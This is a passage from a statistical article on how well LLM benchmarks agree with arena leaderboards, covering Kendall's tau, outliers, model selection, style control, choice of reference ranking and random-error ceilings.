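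The table of 23 models follows this pattern closely. Its 19 possible sets of five neighbouring models have an average tau of 0.36, and its 14 sets of ten have an average of 0.49. Random sets of either size average 0.77. Tau also varies widely among the sets of five neighbours, with three at 1 and two at −0.5.

The BenchBench paper also measured how much tau varies between random model sets of the same size. The standard deviation was close to 0.25 for the smallest sets and fell as the sets grew. For Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench, tau ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99 depending on the number of models, and was 0.87 in a comparison of 20 random models. A paper could therefore describe the agreement between these two benchmarks as moderate or nearly perfect without miscalculating tau.

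Tau varies less between larger sets of models partly because large sets drawn from a limited pool share many models. Two sets of 20 from a pool of 23 have at least 17 models in common, so their taus are bound to be similar. The spread between such sets is therefore weak evidence of how much tau would change with 20 entirely new models.

In an appendix to the paper, average agreement between benchmarks was just under 0.5 among the weakest models, below 0.2 among those in the middle, and about 0.3 among the strongest. The paper notes that the weakest models are easier to order because their scores are more spread out. It also suggests that older models may simply be easier to tell apart, but advises against strong conclusions such as excluding old models from every test. Arena-Hard's agreement is also lowest in the middle, where the models ranked fifth to fourteenth have a tau of 0.22, the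 lowest for any ten consecutive models among the 23.

These exact values may not hold for current models and benchmarks, but the effect of closeness should persist because it requires only that scores contain some error and that some models are nearly equal.

### Outliers and tiers

Machine translation researchers ran into this problem before LLM chatbots existed. They rely on automatic metrics such as BLEU, which scores a translation by how many short word sequences it shares with a human translation. To check a metric, they correlate its scores for a group of translation systems with human ratings. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, re-examined the metrics in a 2019 competition, where people had rated translations on a scale from 0 to 100.

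One or two very bad systems can produce most of the correlation between a metric and human ratings. For English to German translation, the metric YiSi-2 had a Pearson correlation of 0.92 with human ratings over 22 systems, but −0.01 after two outliers were removed. BLEU fell from 0.97 to 0.81. It had looked almost as good as the best metrics with all 22 systems, but was clearly worse without the outliers.

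An outlier can also lower the correlation if the metric scores it inaccurately. For Gujarati-to-English translation, removing one outlier raised YiSi-2's correlation from −0.57 to 0.82. Mathur and colleagues warn against reporting only the correlation without outliers, because a large error on one system is still a fault in the metric.

Their method for finding outliers would also work on arena scores. It computes the median human score and each system's distance from that median, then multiplies the median distance by 1.483. A system is an outlier if its human score is more than 2.5 times this amount from the median. The method ignores the metric's own scores because using them might remove the systems that the metric gets wrong.

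Mathur and colleagues also tested whether metrics work less well on strong systems. Earlier work had found that correlations often fell when only the best few systems remained. To keep the sample size fixed, Mathur and colleagues moved a window of four or eight systems up the ranking, and they found no consistent trend with quality. For German to English, BLEU had a perfect correlation with human ratings for the systems in second to fifth place but a correlation of −1 for the top four, even though the two windows share three systems. Mathur and colleagues suggest that the low correlations arise more because systems are close in quality than because they are strong, since the order of nearly equal systems may be due to chance.

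Tau is much less sensitive to a few outliers than Pearson is. Suppose a benchmark correctly places two outliers among 22 models but orders the other 20 at random. The outliers take part in 41 of the 231 pairs, so the expected tau is only 0.18.

Including models of widely different ability can inflate tau. Suppose 40 models fall into four tiers of ten, and a benchmark always ranks the tiers correctly but orders the models within each tier at random. It orders all 600 pairs between tiers correctly and, on average, half of the 180 pairs within tiers. Its expected tau is 600/780, or 0.77, the same as Arena-Hard's tau over 23 models, and its expected Spearman correlation is about 0.94. Yet this benchmark would be useless for choosing between two models in the same tier.

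### How many models, and which ones

*Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* recommends using at least ten models, and preferably more. They should cover the whole range of sizes, architectures and training methods, and be chosen at random. In the paper's tests, choosing models this way reduced the standard deviation of agreement results from 0.31 to 0.20. It also makes it harder for a benchmark's builder to pick, deliberately or not, models that make the benchmark look good.

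This advice makes tau more stable, but a broad sample provides little information about the few models near the top that buyers usually compare. A random sample of ten of the 427 models on Arena's Text board would include none of the top twenty about 62% of the time. A larger random sample would give a more precise tau, but no buyer would be considering most of the pairs in it.

The same paper therefore recommends reporting results at several levels of detail, for example for groups of 5, 10 and 20 neighbouring models, averaged over groups where there are enough models. It notes that the top three models almost never rank in the same order on different benchmarks. For Arena-Hard, such a report would give 0.77 for all 23 models, averages of 0.49 and 0.36 for groups of ten and five neighbours, and 0.31 for the top ten. The 0.77 figure is useful for separating strong models from weak ones, and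 the 0.31 figure for choosing among the leaders.

Low agreement among closely ranked models may only reflect noise, but high agreement is more informative. The BenchBench paper points out that a benchmark that matches the reference on five such models must also be fairly reliable, since noisy scores would have scrambled the order. The perfect tau for Arena-Hard's top five demonstrates that one set of five isn't enough to show this, but a high average over many such sets would be strong evidence.

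The purpose of the benchmark should therefore decide the model mix. A lightweight test for tracking small models during training needs to rank small models correctly, so adding flagships would only inflate its tau. A benchmark for frontier models needs as many recent, strong models as the builder can run. Either way, it is best to fix the list before calculating any agreement, because dropping one odd model from a small set can change tau considerably, even if the reason is well meant.

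### When each benchmark covers different models

Papers often compare several benchmarks with an arena in one table. The rows may cover different models, because each benchmark's leaderboard can be missing different ones, but readers naturally assume that the models are the same throughout. If one row covers nine models and the next only seven, part of the difference between their tau values may come from which models were included.

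*Auto-Arena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the arena's human users with LLMs. One model writes the questions, two others debate the answers over three rounds, and a committee of five picks the winner. One table reports the Spearman correlation of several benchmarks with Chatbot Arena "on 9 LLMs". Auto-Arena's is the highest, at 0.917, followed by Arena-Hard's at 0.857.

Some of the figures in this table are impossible for nine models without ties. Without ties, the differences in position $d$ add up to zero, so $\sum d^2$ in Spearman's formula is always even. For nine models the coefficient is $1 - \sum d^2/120$, so its possible values are 1/60 apart. The possible values nearest to 0.857 are 0.850 and 0.867.

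| Row in the table | Published Spearman | Nearest values for nine models | Set sizes up to nine that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-Arena | 0.917 | 0.917 | 9 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.857 | 0.850 and 0.867 | 7 or 8 |
| MT-Bench | 0.829 | 0.817 and 0.833 | 6 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 0.821 | 0.817 and 0.833 | 7 |

Auto-Arena's figure most likely covers all nine models, and the other three figures cover six to eight. Ties could in principle produce other values, but it would be quite a coincidence if three separate figures fit smaller sets exactly. The appendix also still describes the main experiment as having seven models.

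The preprint *Auto Arena of LLMs* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) did use seven models, but its table has the same problem. It gives length-controlled AlpacaEval a Spearman correlation of 0.900, which is impossible for seven untied models but possible for five. It also gives MT-Bench 0.829, as before, which is possible for six.

The difference between the versions is largest for the Open LLM Leaderboard, a set of tests for models with public weights. Its correlation with Chatbot Arena was 0.893 in the preprint and −0.154 in the published paper. Only six of the nine models in the published version have public weights, and a correlation of −0.154 is consistent with a comparison of five models with one tie. A reader who took both tables at face value would conclude that one of the benchmarks closest to Chatbot Arena had stopped agreeing with it within a year.

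The reported benefit of the debates also shrank. Removing them lowered Auto-Arena's correlation from 0.964 to 0.500 on seven models, a drop of 0.46, but only from 0.917 to 0.867 on nine, a drop of 0.05.

The comparison between 0.917 and 0.857 is unreliable, though this doesn't show that Auto-Arena is worse than Arena-Hard. With seven models, swapping two neighbours in an otherwise perfect ranking lowers the correlation by 0.036, so the gap between the two figures is smaller than the effect of two such swaps. The remedy is to recalculate Auto-Arena's figure for each comparison using only the models that the other benchmark also covers.

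When Zhao and colleagues added six newer models, for a total of fifteen, Auto-Arena kept a correlation of 0.921 but Arena-Hard's dropped to 0.454. Missing scores or a mix of benchmark versions seems a likelier cause of the 0.454 than real disagreement. Most of the six are stronger than most of the original nine, so the 54 pairs between old and new models should be fairly easy to rank, and Liu and colleagues measured 0.905 for Arena-Hard on their larger set. Some drop is still plausible, because the table of 23 models includes versions of the same six, and Arena-Hard's tau for them is only 0.33.

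*Decentralized Arena* (Yin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents a system in which all the models judge one another, and compares more than a dozen benchmarks with Chatbot Arena on 15, 30 and 66 models. Several figures are the same to three decimals for 30 and 66 models, including 0.935 for AlpacaEval and 0.897 for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Adding 36 models would almost certainly have changed these figures at least slightly, so those benchmarks probably had no scores for the extra models. If so, the column for 66 models shows results for the paper's own system on all 66, but for some of its rivals on 30 or fewer.

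The authors also write that most of the other benchmarks agreed less with Chatbot Arena as the number of models grew. But in their table, agreement rose from 15 to 30 models for ten of the thirteen benchmarks with both figures, and fell for three. A rise is unsurprising if the larger set also covers a wider range of model quality.

Requiring a minimum overlap helps when benchmarks are compared with the arena on different sets of models. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi et al., 2024) included only benchmarks that shared at least 25 models with Chatbot Arena. AlpacaEval shared 38 and MT-Bench 34. The sets still differ, but a difference of four models out of 38 matters much less than a difference of two out of nine. The cleanest solution is to compare all the benchmarks on the models they have in common and to print the number of those models in every row. If too few models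 remain, each pair of benchmarks can have its own common set.

### Why agreement has fallen since release

When Dubois and colleagues introduced length-controlled AlpacaEval in April 2024, it had a Spearman correlation of 0.98 with Chatbot Arena, the highest they knew of for any automatic benchmark. About a year later, Liu and colleagues measured 0.746. They found lower agreement than at release for all the comparable benchmarks they tested, and suggested that the models had become stronger and therefore harder to rank. If so, agreement would decline as models improve.

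Other measurements don't show a steady decline.

| Source | Date | Models, as stated | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubois and colleagues | April 2024 | 38 | 0.98 |
| Zhao and colleagues, preprint | May 2024 | 7 | 0.90 |
| Zhao and colleagues, preprint | May 2024 | 17 | 0.90 |
| Yin and colleagues | May 2025 | 15, 30 and 66 | 0.92 to 0.94 |
| Zhao and colleagues, published version | July 2025 | 9 | 0.82 |
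| Zhao and colleagues, published version | July 2025 | 15 | 0.76 |
| Liu and colleagues, without style control | 2025 | 23 | 0.82 |
| Liu and colleagues, with style control | 2025 | 23 | 0.75 |

Yin and colleagues give figures for "AlpacaEval 2.0" but don't say whether they use the length-controlled scores, so their figures may not be strictly comparable. Even so, the figures in two papers from the first half of 2025 and one from that summer range from 0.75 to 0.94 for essentially the same benchmark, and time alone can't explain the difference.

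Part of the fall comes from a change in the reference ranking. Liu and colleagues used Arena's style-controlled ranks, which did not exist when Dubois and colleagues made their comparison. When Liu and colleagues used the ranks without style control, they found a correlation of 0.815. The change in reference therefore explains about 0.07 of the 0.23 difference, leaving a fall from 0.98 to 0.815.

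Model strength could explain some of the remaining disagreement. For length-controlled AlpacaEval, tau is 0.13 among the ten strongest of the 23 models and 0.47 among the ten weakest, so agreement is lower among strong models. But 0.47 is also low, which suggests that strength isn't the only problem. The closeness of the weak models doesn't fully explain it either, because Arena-Hard reaches 0.78 on the same ten.

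The range of model ability may matter more. At release, AlpacaEval's leaderboard included models as weak as Alpaca 7B, which had a length-controlled score of 5.9%. In the newer comparison, the lowest score among the 23 models is 20.0%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which once ranked near the middle, is third from the bottom. The newer comparison therefore seems to lack many of the original's pairs that were easy to rank.

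Adding weaker models to a comparison can raise the correlation considerably. Suppose 15 weaker models are added to the 23 that gave a correlation of 0.815, making 38 as in the original comparison, and both AlpacaEval and the arena rank all 15 below the other 23. If they also agree on the order of the 15, the correlation rises to 0.96, although AlpacaEval still makes the same mistakes on the 23. Even if the order of the 15 is random, the expected correlation is 0.90. A change in the model mix could therefore produce most of the fall in correlation without the benchmark getting any worse at ranking a given pair.

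Another possible explanation is that developers trained their models to do well on AlpacaEval. Dubois and colleagues saw signs of this with the original scores, which favoured long answers. When they corrected for length, open models trained on human feedback lost the most places, as one would expect if their developers had been exploiting the bias. Correcting for length removes that advantage, but developers could find others.

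The other possibility is that the benchmark's fixed parts are out of date. AlpacaEval compares each model's answers to 805 instructions with those of GPT-4 Turbo from late 2023, and a version of GPT-4 Turbo also acts as the judge. This baseline scores 50% by definition and was the strongest model on the leaderboard at release. Three of the 23 models now score above 50%, so the judge mostly prefers their answers to GPT-4 Turbo's, and it may be less able to tell which of the three is best.

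The table of 23 models can't separate these explanations, because only about four of the models existed when Dubois and colleagues published their result. A better test would compare the original 38 models' AlpacaEval scores with a recent arena ranking. If the correlation is still close to 0.98, the newer models caused the fall, and adding them in groups from weak to strong would show where agreement drops. If the correlation is much lower, the arena's ranking of the old models has changed.

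## Choosing the arena ranking to compare against

An arena publishes many rankings, and a benchmark can agree well with one and poorly with another, even for the same models. Arena has a separate board for each kind of task, and it divides the Text board by subject, difficulty and language. It also offers rankings with and without style control. A claim of agreement with Arena is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher names the ranking and its date.

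### Board, category and date

The Text board opens on the Overall category, and readers can filter for others (Arena, 2026). Overall combines votes on many kinds of prompts. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reports that in mid-2025, prompts came in over 100 languages, with slightly more than half in English. About 37% of prompts counted as hard, 26% involved coding, 12% were creative writing and 7% were mathematics, with some prompts in several categories. Most of the votes behind Overall therefore come from prompts outside the scope of a benchmark of English creative writing.

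Language can matter a great deal. A study of models for Basque compared Basque and Spanish tests with a Basque arena. The Basque tests tracked the arena's ranking, with Spearman correlations above 0.80, but the Spanish tests did not. A good Basque benchmark could therefore look poor if its builder compared it with an arena where people mostly vote on answers in other languages.

Narrow boards have fewer votes, so their rankings are noisier. Arena's Hard category includes about a third of all prompts, but Expert, which Arena added in November 2025 along with eight occupational boards, includes only 5.5%. With that share of the votes, confidence intervals are about four times as wide as on the full board. On a small board such as the French one, matching the benchmark's language may not be worth the extra noise.

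The prompts in a category can also change while its name stays the same, because an LLM sorts them and LMArena sometimes replaces that LLM. In 2025 LMArena changed the model that labels prompts as "instruction following". In its own check, 57% of the old model's "instruction following" labels were correct, compared with 89% of the new model's. The category shrank as a result. In October 2025 LMArena also removed prompts that only looked like code from the Coding category, and it applied the new rule to old votes. Comparisons with the Coding board from before that month therefore used a different set of prompts from later ones.

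Rankings also change from day to day. Arena's changelog has entries on 19 of the first 26 days of October 2026. Most entries add a model, which moves others down a place but hardly changes their order, so it has little effect on tau. Changes to the votes affect it more. After a vote, the site that LMArena launched on 27 May 2025 lets people continue with two new models, which receive the winning answer as context. About 30% of the votes came from these later rounds, and counting them lowered the scores of all the Gemini models.

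A ranking downloaded from Arena may not match the live ranking on that day. In *Text style control is out of sync*, the user andreferretti noticed that Gemini Flash 3.5 was in the live top ten but missing from the downloadable file. Arena then updated the file by hand. It is safest to record the date of the ranking itself and keep a copy.

A benchmark builder should make all these choices before calculating tau. With dozens of rankings available, some will agree with a benchmark better than others by chance alone, so a builder who tries them all and reports the highest tau will overstate the agreement.

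### How style control works

People tend to vote for longer and more heavily formatted answers, so a model can rise in the ranking by changing how it writes. Style control estimates how much length and formatting affect votes and removes that effect from the scores. LMSYS (2024) introduced it on 28 August 2024, and *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang) explains the method.

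It starts by counting four features of each answer: the length in tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and the numbers of headers, bold passages and list items. For each feature $f$, it then calculates the relative difference between answers A and B:

$$z = \frac{f_A - f_B}{f_A + f_B}$$

Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional. A 20-token gap becomes 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, and 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens. The method also standardises each difference, using its spread over all battles, so that the four features are comparable.

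The next step adds the four differences to the Bradley-Terry model, each with its own coefficient $\gamma_k$:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\xi_A - \xi_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k)}}$$

Logistic regression estimates the strengths and the style coefficients together. Their effects are separable because a model's answers are sometimes longer than its opponent's and sometimes shorter. If models win more often when their answers are unusually long, the length coefficient accounts for those extra wins instead of the strengths.

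*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists the coefficients that Arena published in 2024. The coefficient was 0.249 for length, 0.031 for list items, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold passages, so length mattered far more than the rest. If two models are equally strong but one writes an answer that is one standard deviation longer on the relative scale, its odds of winning are $e^{0.249}$, or 1.28 to one, a 56% chance. This advantage equals about 43 points on the leaderboard's scale, more than the 34 points that separated the first and fifteenth models on the Text board in November 2026.

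The adjusted score estimates how a model would do if both answers had the same length and formatting. A gap of 100 points still means winning 64% of the votes, but only between answers of equal style. Style control may also remove some real quality, because an answer may be longer for a good reason. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang give the example of a model that writes out its reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better.

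The choice of features also affects the result. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, applied several versions to votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. Ratings that controlled for formatting alone had a Pearson correlation of 0.985 with the unadjusted ones, yet Mistral Large fell from 3rd place to 24th. When they added length, vocabulary and sentence structure, 36 of the 116 models moved at least ten places. They recommend publishing the adjusted and unadjusted rankings side by side, which would be sensible for agreement tests too. Arena's *Sentiment Control* experiment also adjusts for the number of emoji and how positive or negative the answer sounds.

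Coefficients from one arena may not suit another. Huang and colleagues had ten AI agents each train a chatbot from the same base model, then had people compare the chatbots in two rounds of voting. In the first round, list items and bold text had larger coefficients than length. In the second, length had the largest coefficient, at 0.394, and the effect of bold text had vanished. The estimates are rough because the rounds had about 800 and 1,100 votes, but they suggest that researchers should fit the coefficients to the same votes they use for the ranking.

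According to Huang and colleagues, style control has been the default view on Arena since May 2025. *Hunyuan-TurboS* (2025), a technical report on a Tencent model, includes a copy of the leaderboard from 18 May that still sorts by the unadjusted score and shows the style-controlled rank in a second column. The change therefore probably came in the last two weeks of the month, perhaps with the new site on 27 May. Papers that took "the Arena ranking" from the front page most likely used unadjusted scores before the change and adjusted scores after it. The exception is the Search board, which Arena returned to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model in August 2025 because style affected votes differently there.

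### Arena-Hard against three arena rankings

*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024), the Arena-Hard paper, illustrates how much the reference matters. It compared Arena-Hard, length-controlled AlpacaEval and MT-Bench with different Chatbot Arena rankings, using the 20 highest-ranked arena models that also had AlpacaEval scores. One was the general English ranking of 13 April 2024, another used only hard English prompts, and a third added style control to the hard-prompt ranking.

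The table gives tau, with the number of discordant pairs out of 190 in parentheses. The counts are calculated from the published taus, all of which are consistent with rankings of 20 models without ties.

| Target benchmark | General English | Hard English prompts | Hard English prompts, style-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 0.80 (19) | 0.87 (12) | 0.85 (14) |
| Arena-Hard, style-controlled | – | – | 0.94 (6) |
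| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 0.78 (21) | – | 0.71 (28) |
| MT-Bench | 0.64 (34) | – | 0.78 (21) |

AlpacaEval agrees with the general arena ranking about as closely as Arena-Hard does, and much more closely than MT-Bench. When the style-controlled ranking is the reference instead, MT-Bench moves up to second place and AlpacaEval drops to third. A builder who wanted to show that a new benchmark beats AlpacaEval would find it easier with the style-controlled ranking.

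The 20 models are the same throughout, so the model mix can't explain the swap. The two references differ in prompts and style adjustment, and possibly in date, because the paper doesn't date the votes on hard prompts. It also reports no AlpacaEval or MT-Bench results for hard prompts without style control, so the effects can't be separated.

For Arena-Hard, the effects of prompt selection and style control can be separated. Switching the arena ranking from all English prompts to hard ones removed seven discordant pairs, as one might expect, since Arena-Hard consists of hard prompts from the arena. Adding style control to the arena alone then created two more, presumably because Arena-Hard's judge still rewarded style while the arena ranking no longer did. Adjusting Arena-Hard's scores for style as well removed eight. Overall, Kendall's tau rose from 0.80 to 0.94 with 13 fewer discordant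 pairs, seven from the change of prompts and six from controlling style in both rankings.

The paper's abstract reports a 98.6% correlation with human preference rankings. This is the Spearman correlation for the most favourable combination, with hard prompts and style control on both sides. The Spearman correlation with the general English ranking was 93.2%.

Among the 23 models from Liu and colleagues, switching to style-controlled arena ranks lowered AlpacaEval's Spearman correlation by about 0.07. Length-controlled AlpacaEval corrects for length but not for headers, bold text or lists, so it may still reward formatting that the style-controlled arena ranking doesn't. Style control alone could therefore explain AlpacaEval's smaller drop in Spearman correlation among the 20 models, from 0.919 to 0.881.

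MT-Bench's increase is harder to explain, and it is much smaller by Spearman's coefficient, which rose from 0.899 to 0.907, than by Kendall's tau. Switching to the new reference removed 13 discordant pairs but barely reduced the squared rank differences, so some models must still have been ranked far from their arena positions.

Applying style control to both rankings doesn't always improve agreement. On the 23 models, adjusting Arena-Hard's scores as well lowered tau from 0.77 to 0.72. The models and the date differ from those in the Arena-Hard paper, so it's unclear which result is more typical. A builder should report tau with and without style control on the benchmark's scores.

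To separate the effect of specialisation from that of style control, a builder can compute general and specialised rankings from the same votes, each with and without style control, and calculate tau against all four. LMArena's public July 2025 data release includes length and formatting counts for every conversation, and its public Arena-Rank code includes an example for the style-controlled leaderboard. The release covers only part of the votes, so rankings computed from it will be noisier than those on the live leaderboard.

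### One reference or several

Even the best-chosen arena ranking is only one reference, and another respected benchmark may order the models differently. *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* calculated tau for every pair of seven well-known benchmarks, including Chatbot Arena. The last column here shows each benchmark's average tau with the other six.

| Benchmark | Tau with Chatbot Arena | Average tau with the other six |
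|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| AlpacaEval | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| MMLU | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| AGIEval | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 0.36 | 0.65 |

The paper's main example is AlpacaEval, which has a tau of 0.82 with Chatbot Arena but only 0.57 with MT-Bench, although these two references are supposed to measure similar abilities. A benchmark builder who uses only one reference could therefore report either strong or mediocre agreement, depending on which one they choose.

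However, part of this variation must come from comparing different sets of models. AlpacaEval's tau of 0.82 with the arena means that they disagree on 9% of model pairs, and MT-Bench's tau of 0.87 means that it disagrees with the arena on 6.5%. If AlpacaEval and MT-Bench order a pair differently, one of them must also disagree with the arena on that pair. So if all three comparisons used the same models, AlpacaEval and MT-Bench could disagree on at most 15.5% of pairs, and their tau would be at least 0.69, ignoring ties. The published tau is 0.57, so the comparisons must have used different models.

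The same argument applies to the lowest figure, the Open LLM Leaderboard's tau of 0.36 with the arena. The leaderboard has a tau of 0.81 with MMLU, and MMLU has a tau of 0.76 with the arena, so if all three were compared on the same models, the leaderboard's tau with the arena would be at least 0.57. The paper computes each figure on 20 randomly picked models, evidently not always the same 20. The choice of reference still matters, but these figures exaggerate its effect.

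The paper recommends combining several reference benchmarks by ranking models on their mean win rate. A model's win rate on a benchmark is the share of the other models that it beats. If a model beats all ten of its rivals on one benchmark, eight on a second and six on a third, its win rates are 1, 0.8 and 0.6, and its mean win rate is 0.8. This method gives benchmarks with different scales equal weight and reduces the influence of one odd reference. But the win rates are only comparable if the benchmarks cover the same models, because beating eight weak rivals counts as much as beating eight strong ones.

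In the paper's tests, using a combined reference instead of an arbitrary single one lowered the standard deviation of the agreement results from 0.31 to 0.23. The paper reports this as a 30% reduction, although the rounded figures give 26%. Also following the paper's advice on models and metrics lowered it to 0.10. The results therefore depend less on arbitrary choices, but this doesn't make the combined ranking a better standard. A researcher with a good reason to prefer one reference isn't choosing arbitrarily.

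The main objection is that averaging unlike benchmarks makes it unclear what the reference measures. In the table above, MMLU, a multiple-choice test, has the highest average agreement with the other six, so it is the best of the group by that standard. This largely reflects which benchmarks were included. MMLU, BIG-Bench Hard, AGIEval and the Open LLM Leaderboard consist mostly of questions with fixed answers, and they tend to agree with one another. Averaging all seven would favour a new benchmark of that kind over one that predicts what people like in a chatbot.

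In their experiment, Huang and colleagues summarised each of ten chatbots by its median progress on 12 benchmarks, and this combined measure had a correlation of 0.73 with people's ratings. A single benchmark, WildBench, reached 0.95, while the chatbot with the best score on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, came eighth out of ten with the voters. The 0.95 is probably somewhat too high, since it is one of the best results among many benchmarks and covers few models. But the pattern makes sense, because WildBench uses an LLM judge to compare answers to real users' requests, which is much closer to what the voters were doing.

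*Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* partly anticipates the objection by recommending that builders combine only benchmarks that suit the purpose of the test. That helps, but someone still has to decide which benchmarks belong together, so the choice remains partly arbitrary. If a benchmark is claimed to predict human preference, a matching arena ranking should be the main reference, with a combined ranking as a second check. For a benchmark of general ability, the combined ranking could reasonably be the main reference and the arena ranking the second check.

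*Benchmark^2*, from January 2026, avoids much of the blurring by comparing each benchmark only with others in the same field. But benchmarks can agree with each other and still rank models wrongly. OlympiadBench and OmniMath rank models almost identically, so each raises the other's average agreement, as if one benchmark were counted twice. AIME 2024 agrees less with the group, but we can't tell from peer agreement whether it is noisy, it tests something different, or the others share a flaw.

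Builders can use a ready-made combined index instead of assembling their own reference. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the testing company Artificial Analysis publishes its own index. Both cover recent models, unlike BenchBench's data. They measure general capability more than what people prefer in a conversation, so they suit some target benchmarks better than others. A builder also needs to check whether the index already includes the target benchmark, because any benchmark will agree to some extent with an average that includes it.

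## Allowing for random error in both rankings

Every leaderboard score comes from a limited number of votes or prompts. Repeating the measurement would change the scores slightly and reverse the order of some closely scored models. Two rankings can measure the same quality and still disagree on some pairs, which keeps tau below 1. Before concluding from a tau of 0.7 that two rankings measure different qualities, a researcher needs to know how high tau would be if random error were the only source of disagreement.

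### How random error limits tau

Suppose that one model is truly better than another by $d$ points, and that the ranking measures this gap with a standard error of $s$, the typical size of the random error in the difference. If the errors follow a normal curve, the ranking puts the pair in the right order with probability $\Phi(d/s)$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below $x$. A correct order counts as 1 and a wrong order as −1, so the pair's expected agreement with the truth is

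$$2\,\Phi(d/s) - 1$$

This is 0 for two equally good models, 0.68 when the gap is one standard error, and 0.95 when it is two.

An agreement test compares two rankings that both contain error. They agree on a pair if both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, the pair's expected contribution to tau is the product of the two rankings' values. Averaging over all pairs gives the highest tau to expect from two rankings that measure the same thing:

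$$\tau_{\text{ceiling}} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left[2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{d_{ij}}{s_{ij}}\right) - 1\right]\left[2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{d'_{ij}}{s'_{ij}}\right) - 1\right]$$

Here $d$ and $s$ are the gap and standard error in the arena, and $d'$ and $s'$ are those on the benchmark. This is an average, so a single test can exceed it by chance.

In early September 2026, for example, Claude Fable 5 led the Arena leaderboard with 1,507 points, give or take 5, and Claude Opus 4.6 was second with 1,505, give or take 4, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary in Chinese. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so the standard errors are 2.55 and 2.04. The standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{2.55^2 + 2.04^2}$, or 3.27. If the true gap is 2 points, $d/s$ is 0.61, and the arena has a 73% chance of ordering the pair correctly. Its expected agreement with the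 true order is 0.46. The expected agreement between two independent runs of the arena is 0.46 squared, or 0.21, so they would put the two models in the same order only about 61% of the time.

For simplicity, this calculation treats the errors of the two scores as independent, although both scores come from the same Bradley-Terry fit. It also assumes the measured gap is the true gap, but the 95% interval for the gap runs from about −4 to 8 points, so Claude Opus 4.6 could well be the better model.

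The same method works for more than two models. The table below adds the leaders from the last full week of November, again from IT之家. The top ten scored from 1,501 to 1,527 points, with intervals of ±3 to ±10.

| Models | Expected tau with the true order | Expected tau between two runs of the arena |
|---|---|---|
| Top two, September | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Top two, November | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| Top ten, November | 0.77 | 0.68 |

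A benchmark that measured Arena voters' preferences with no random error would still have an expected tau of only 0.77 with the arena on these ten models. The real ceiling is probably slightly lower, because random error also makes the published scores more spread out than the true ones. On a broad set of models, the ceiling is much closer to 1 because most pairs are many standard errors apart. This is one reason tau is lower among models with close scores.

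### How many votes a secure order needs

Standard errors shrink slowly as votes accumulate, usually with the square root of the number of votes. In July 2026, IT之家 listed Claude Fable 5 at ±8 after 7,252 votes. By September it had 27,189 votes, almost four times as many. Square-root scaling would have given an interval of about ±4, but the listed interval was ±5.

With the September intervals, the arena had a 90% chance of detecting a gap of about 11 points between its top two models. To detect a 2-point gap equally well, it would need about 28 times as many votes for each model. By late November, the two models ranked sixth and seventh, one point apart.

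Even a detectable gap can be small in practice. A model with a 15-point lead wins about 52% of the votes if ties count as half a win. If 27.5% of the votes are ties, that equals about 53% of the decided votes.

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, works out how many decided votes a direct comparison of two models needs. If the better model's true win rate is $0.5 + \delta$, the number is roughly

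$$n \approx \frac{2.63}{\delta^2}$$

The constant 2.63 gives a 90% chance of detecting the difference in a two-sided test at the 5% level. A win rate of 60% requires 263 votes, 55% requires about 1,050, and the previous example's 53% requires about 3,000. An arena can use fewer direct votes between two models because the Bradley-Terry model also uses their battles against shared opponents, but separating close models still takes a lot of data.

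In Lee's worked example, a model wins 56% of 50 pilot votes, which implies that 731 votes are needed. But a win rate from 50 votes has a standard error of 7 percentage points, so the true requirement could be fewer than 70 votes or many thousands. It is safer to decide in advance what difference would matter and use that as $\delta$.

Lee also examined pairs of models with at least 200 decided votes in Chatbot Arena data. In half of these pairs, the stronger model won at least 82% of the time, a difference that 26 votes would be enough to detect. But 17.6% of the pairs had win rates within 10 points of even. Lee says these need 500 votes or more, although the formula gives 263 for a pair exactly 10 points from even. Lee also proves that if all kinds of prompts are about equally informative, no way of dividing votes among them does substantially better than following their natural proportions.

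A comparison of two models may be inconclusive only because there were too few votes, so an inconclusive result doesn't show that the models are equally good. The same caution applies to agreement tests with few models or prompts.

### When two votes decide first place

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested how few votes they would have to remove to change the top of a leaderboard. In a set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, removing two was enough to move GPT-4-1106-preview into first place, ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview. Removing three was enough to change which models were in the top five.

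Because trying every possible set of votes would take far too long, the method estimates how much each vote affects the gap between two models, removes the most influential ones, and refits the Bradley-Terry model to confirm that the order has changed. Every reversal it reports is therefore real, but it may miss smaller sets of votes that would also reverse the order.

In both votes, GPT-4-1106-preview lost to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Upsets like these have an unusually large effect on the fit because the statistical model assigns them such low probabilities.

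| Data | Votes or games removed | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena, LLM judge | 9 | 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Webdev Arena | 18 | 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 | 24,469 | 0.25% |
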